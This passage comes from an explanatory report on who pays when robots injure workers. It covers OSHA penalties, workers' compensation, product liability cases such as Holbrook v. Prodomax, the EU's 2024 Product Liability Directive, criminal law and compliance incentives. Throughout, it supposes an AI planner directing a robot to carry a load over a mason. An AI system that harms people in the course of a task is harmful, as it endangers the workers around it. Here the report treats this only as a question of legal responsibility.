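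The penalty will probably cost Fuyao less than the other terms. The company must hire a safety manager and 12 full-time safety professionals, cover every shift and give them authority to halt work. If each of the 13 cost $80,000 a year, together they would cost over $1 million in the first year alone. Outside auditors will also inspect the plant every year. OSHA could ask a robot's owner for similar terms, such as an independent review of the planner's logs or a person on every shift who can stop the fleet.

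### Why injured workers sue the robot's maker

The mason and the rigger receive none of the OSHA penalty, and the Occupational Safety and Health Act doesn't give them a right to sue over the violation. They would first claim workers' compensation, insurance that pays for medical care and part of lost wages regardless of fault. In exchange, workers usually can't sue their own employer. This bars the rigger from suing the robot's owner, who employs him or her. The mason works for someone else and generally can sue the owner, although some states also shield other contractors on the site from these suits. Both workers can sue the companies that made the robot and its planner.

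A death at the Ventra Ionia auto-parts factory in Michigan shows why families sue companies other than the employer. Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician, died in July 2015 when a robot crushed her head. The safety fine in the case was $7,000, according to Food Manufacturing's *Widower sues equipment manufacturers*. Ventra stopped paying compensation the following April, arguing that she had acted outside the scope of her job, and later settled with her husband, William, for $125,000. State law made compensation the "exclusive remedy" against the employer, as federal judge Jarbou noted in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, so he sued six other companies.

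Finding the right company took years. One robot maker left the suit in 2019 because none of its machines were involved, according to Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*. Two Fanuc companies left by agreement in 2021. Flex-N-Gate, the Ventra affiliate that had ordered the assembly line, also left because it was neither a manufacturer nor a seller. That left Prodomax, the integrator that had designed, built and installed the line.

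### Whether a planner is a product

*Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (Jarbou, 2021) describes an accident that depended on software but involved no AI. The line had several zones, and opening a zone's door shut down only that zone. A robot had jammed while reaching over a lowered wall into the next zone. Holbrook apparently climbed over the same wall to free it, instead of going around to the other door, so the zone she entered stayed live. Its sensors then seem to have wrongly reported that a fixture was empty, and a robot from a third zone brought in a new part and struck her. A shift of four millimeters was enough to cause this grounding error.

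William Holbrook argued that the line's control program should have shut down every zone when any door opened, and within hours of the death somebody reprogrammed it to do roughly that. Jarbou held that the program was a product under Michigan law, or at least part of the line's design, even though Prodomax had finished it on site. This reasoning fits an AI planner well, because the robot would have no instructions without it.

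Classifying software as a product can both help and hurt injured people. The ruling left the software open to a product liability claim, but it also meant that Holbrook's husband could not bring an ordinary negligence claim and that Michigan's cap on damages applied unless he could prove gross negligence. Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022), a law firm's analysis, suggests that the decision may be an outlier, since courts have largely found that software is not a product. In 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed, so the trend may be changing. A vendor that sells planning as an online subscription would have the best chance of arguing that it provides a service.

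Prodomax also argued that it wasn't liable because Holbrook had misused the line. Jarbou rejected this defense because the company had foreseen the misuse. Its engineering manager said the walls were there to stop people from crossing between zones, yet the lowered wall stood only 37 inches above a platform beside it. The decision allowed the claim to continue but did not establish that the line was defective. A planner's vendor would face the same difficulty if it blamed the mason for standing under a load, since it is well known in construction that people do this.

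A violation of the fall-zone rule would not be enough for the mason to win a case against the vendor, because OSHA's rule binds employers. The mason would have to show that the planner's design was defective, probably by proving that a reasonable alternative design would have kept the panel away from the mason. Evidence that competing planners check for people under the load would help a great deal.

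### Large claims and uncertain results

The sums claimed in these lawsuits can far exceed OSHA penalties. Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician, is suing Tesla and Fanuc for $51 million over an injury in July 2023 at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California. Manufacturing Dive reports that he was helping to take apart a Fanuc robot when its arm allegedly struck him without warning, with the force of a counterbalance weight of about 8,000 pounds. The Independent reports that the claim includes $20 million for pain and suffering and $8 million for lost future earnings, and quotes his lawyer as saying the figures could change.

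These are allegations, and the damages are only what Hinterdobler has demanded. Manufacturing Dive describes Hinterdobler as a former Tesla employee, so Tesla will probably argue that workers' compensation bars the claim against it unless an exception applies. Fanuc would not have that protection. The accident also seems to have had little to do with planning, since the robot was already off the production line. Like Elsea and Holbrook, Hinterdobler was hurt while dealing with a robot that was not in normal production, and Layne found that most recorded robot deaths involved maintenance. A planner that obeyed every lifting rule would have done little to protect any of the three.

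Manufacturers can also avoid liability entirely. In a 2026 trial over a pedestrian's death, the plaintiffs argued that a Daimler truck was defective because it lacked a driver-assistance system. The jury assigned Daimler no fault, the driver and the trucking company 85%, and the pedestrian 15%, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Shook Secures Trial Victory for Daimler Truck North America in Novel Case* (2026), an account by Daimler's lawyers. A robot maker could use a similar defense if it offered a person detector as an option and the contractor declined to buy it. The defense would be weaker for an AI-directed robot because there is no driver to take most of the blame.

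### The new EU product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A robot sold the week before stays under the 1985 rules, even if it injures someone in 2029.

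The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Liability therefore does not depend on whether anybody read the planner's log, though the log could be important evidence. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the claim looks plausible. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the maker can try to rebut the presumption.

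The same presumption applies if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If a mobile robot lacked the supervisory function that the Machinery Regulation will require, and someone was hurt because nobody could stop it remotely, the presumption would count against the robot's maker. A plan that broke only a workplace rule would not trigger the presumption, because that rule is not a product requirement. The injured worker could still argue that people are entitled to expect a lifting robot not to carry loads over them.

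The directive also deals with updates better than machinery law does. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. It loses that defense if the defect came from software or an update under its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. So an overnight change to the planner may need no new check before release, but the manufacturer is still liable for the harm that change causes. If the planner came from a separate vendor, the vendor and the robot's maker can each be liable for the full damage. Either could try to show that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes that defense.

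Because these rules are in a directive, member states must put them into national law by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, an injured worker there generally can't use the directive directly against a private company. The national court would have to rely on existing law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as it can. A maker that sells the same robot across Europe could therefore face different rules for a while.

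Claims against employers fall under national law rather than the directive, and several countries protect employers through their accident insurance systems, much as American states do. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI.

### Criminal liability

Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, an employer commits a crime if it willfully violates a standard and the violation kills an employee. Ajin pleaded guilty to this offense, a misdemeanor (Insurance Journal, 2020). According to the Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, workers had entered cells without lockout at least five times in the 15 minutes before Elsea's injury, in front of supervisors who did nothing. The company paid the maximum fine of $500,000 and $1 million in restitution,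 and received three years' probation under a safety plan with an outside auditor.

The federal crime of willfully violating a safety rule and causing a worker's death requires a violation of a standard, so it does not cover the general duty clause. An employer that knowingly let a humanoid work where it could fall on people might commit no federal safety crime if one of them died, because no specific standard addresses that hazard. State prosecutors could still consider manslaughter charges. The planner can't be willful, so a prosecutor would have to show what the people in charge knew.

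### Whether liability gives companies reason to comply

Liability alone gives employers little financial reason to make robots safer. Suppose a robot without a certain check has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone each year. Even if every death brought the maximum penalty for a serious violation, the expected fine would be about $17 a year, or about $166 at the maximum for a willful violation. No employer would buy a better sensor to save that amount. Workers' compensation insurance adds some pressure because premiums tend to rise after claims, but employers are still protected from the largest lawsuits, even though they have the most control over how the robot is used.

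People who put more trust in liability can apply the same arithmetic to a robot's maker. In the Daimler case, the jury valued the death itself at $5 million. If the maker had to pay that much for each death, its expected cost would be $5,000 per robot per year, enough to justify a good deal of engineering. A software check costs little to copy across thousands of robots. The Ventra line needed only hours of reprogramming to remove the hazard that killed Holbrook, and a maker that expects a jury to hear such a fact has good reason to reprogram its robots before anyone is killed.

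The second argument is right about makers, but it depends on injured workers winning their lawsuits. Damages caps, doubts about software and verdicts like Daimler's all reduce the expected $5,000, while the EU's presumptions should raise it for robots sold there. For employers, current penalties are too small to have much effect unless a violation is willful or repeated, or a settlement changes how the site works. Contracts could help, because a large contractor can refuse to buy a planner whose vendor won't share the cost of an accident.

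Delay may be easier to fix than the size of the penalties. US mine safety law already requires operators to correct a hazard while they contest a citation. If the same rule applied to robots, the owner of the facade robot could contest the fine for ten years but would have to keep the panels away from the masons in the meantime.
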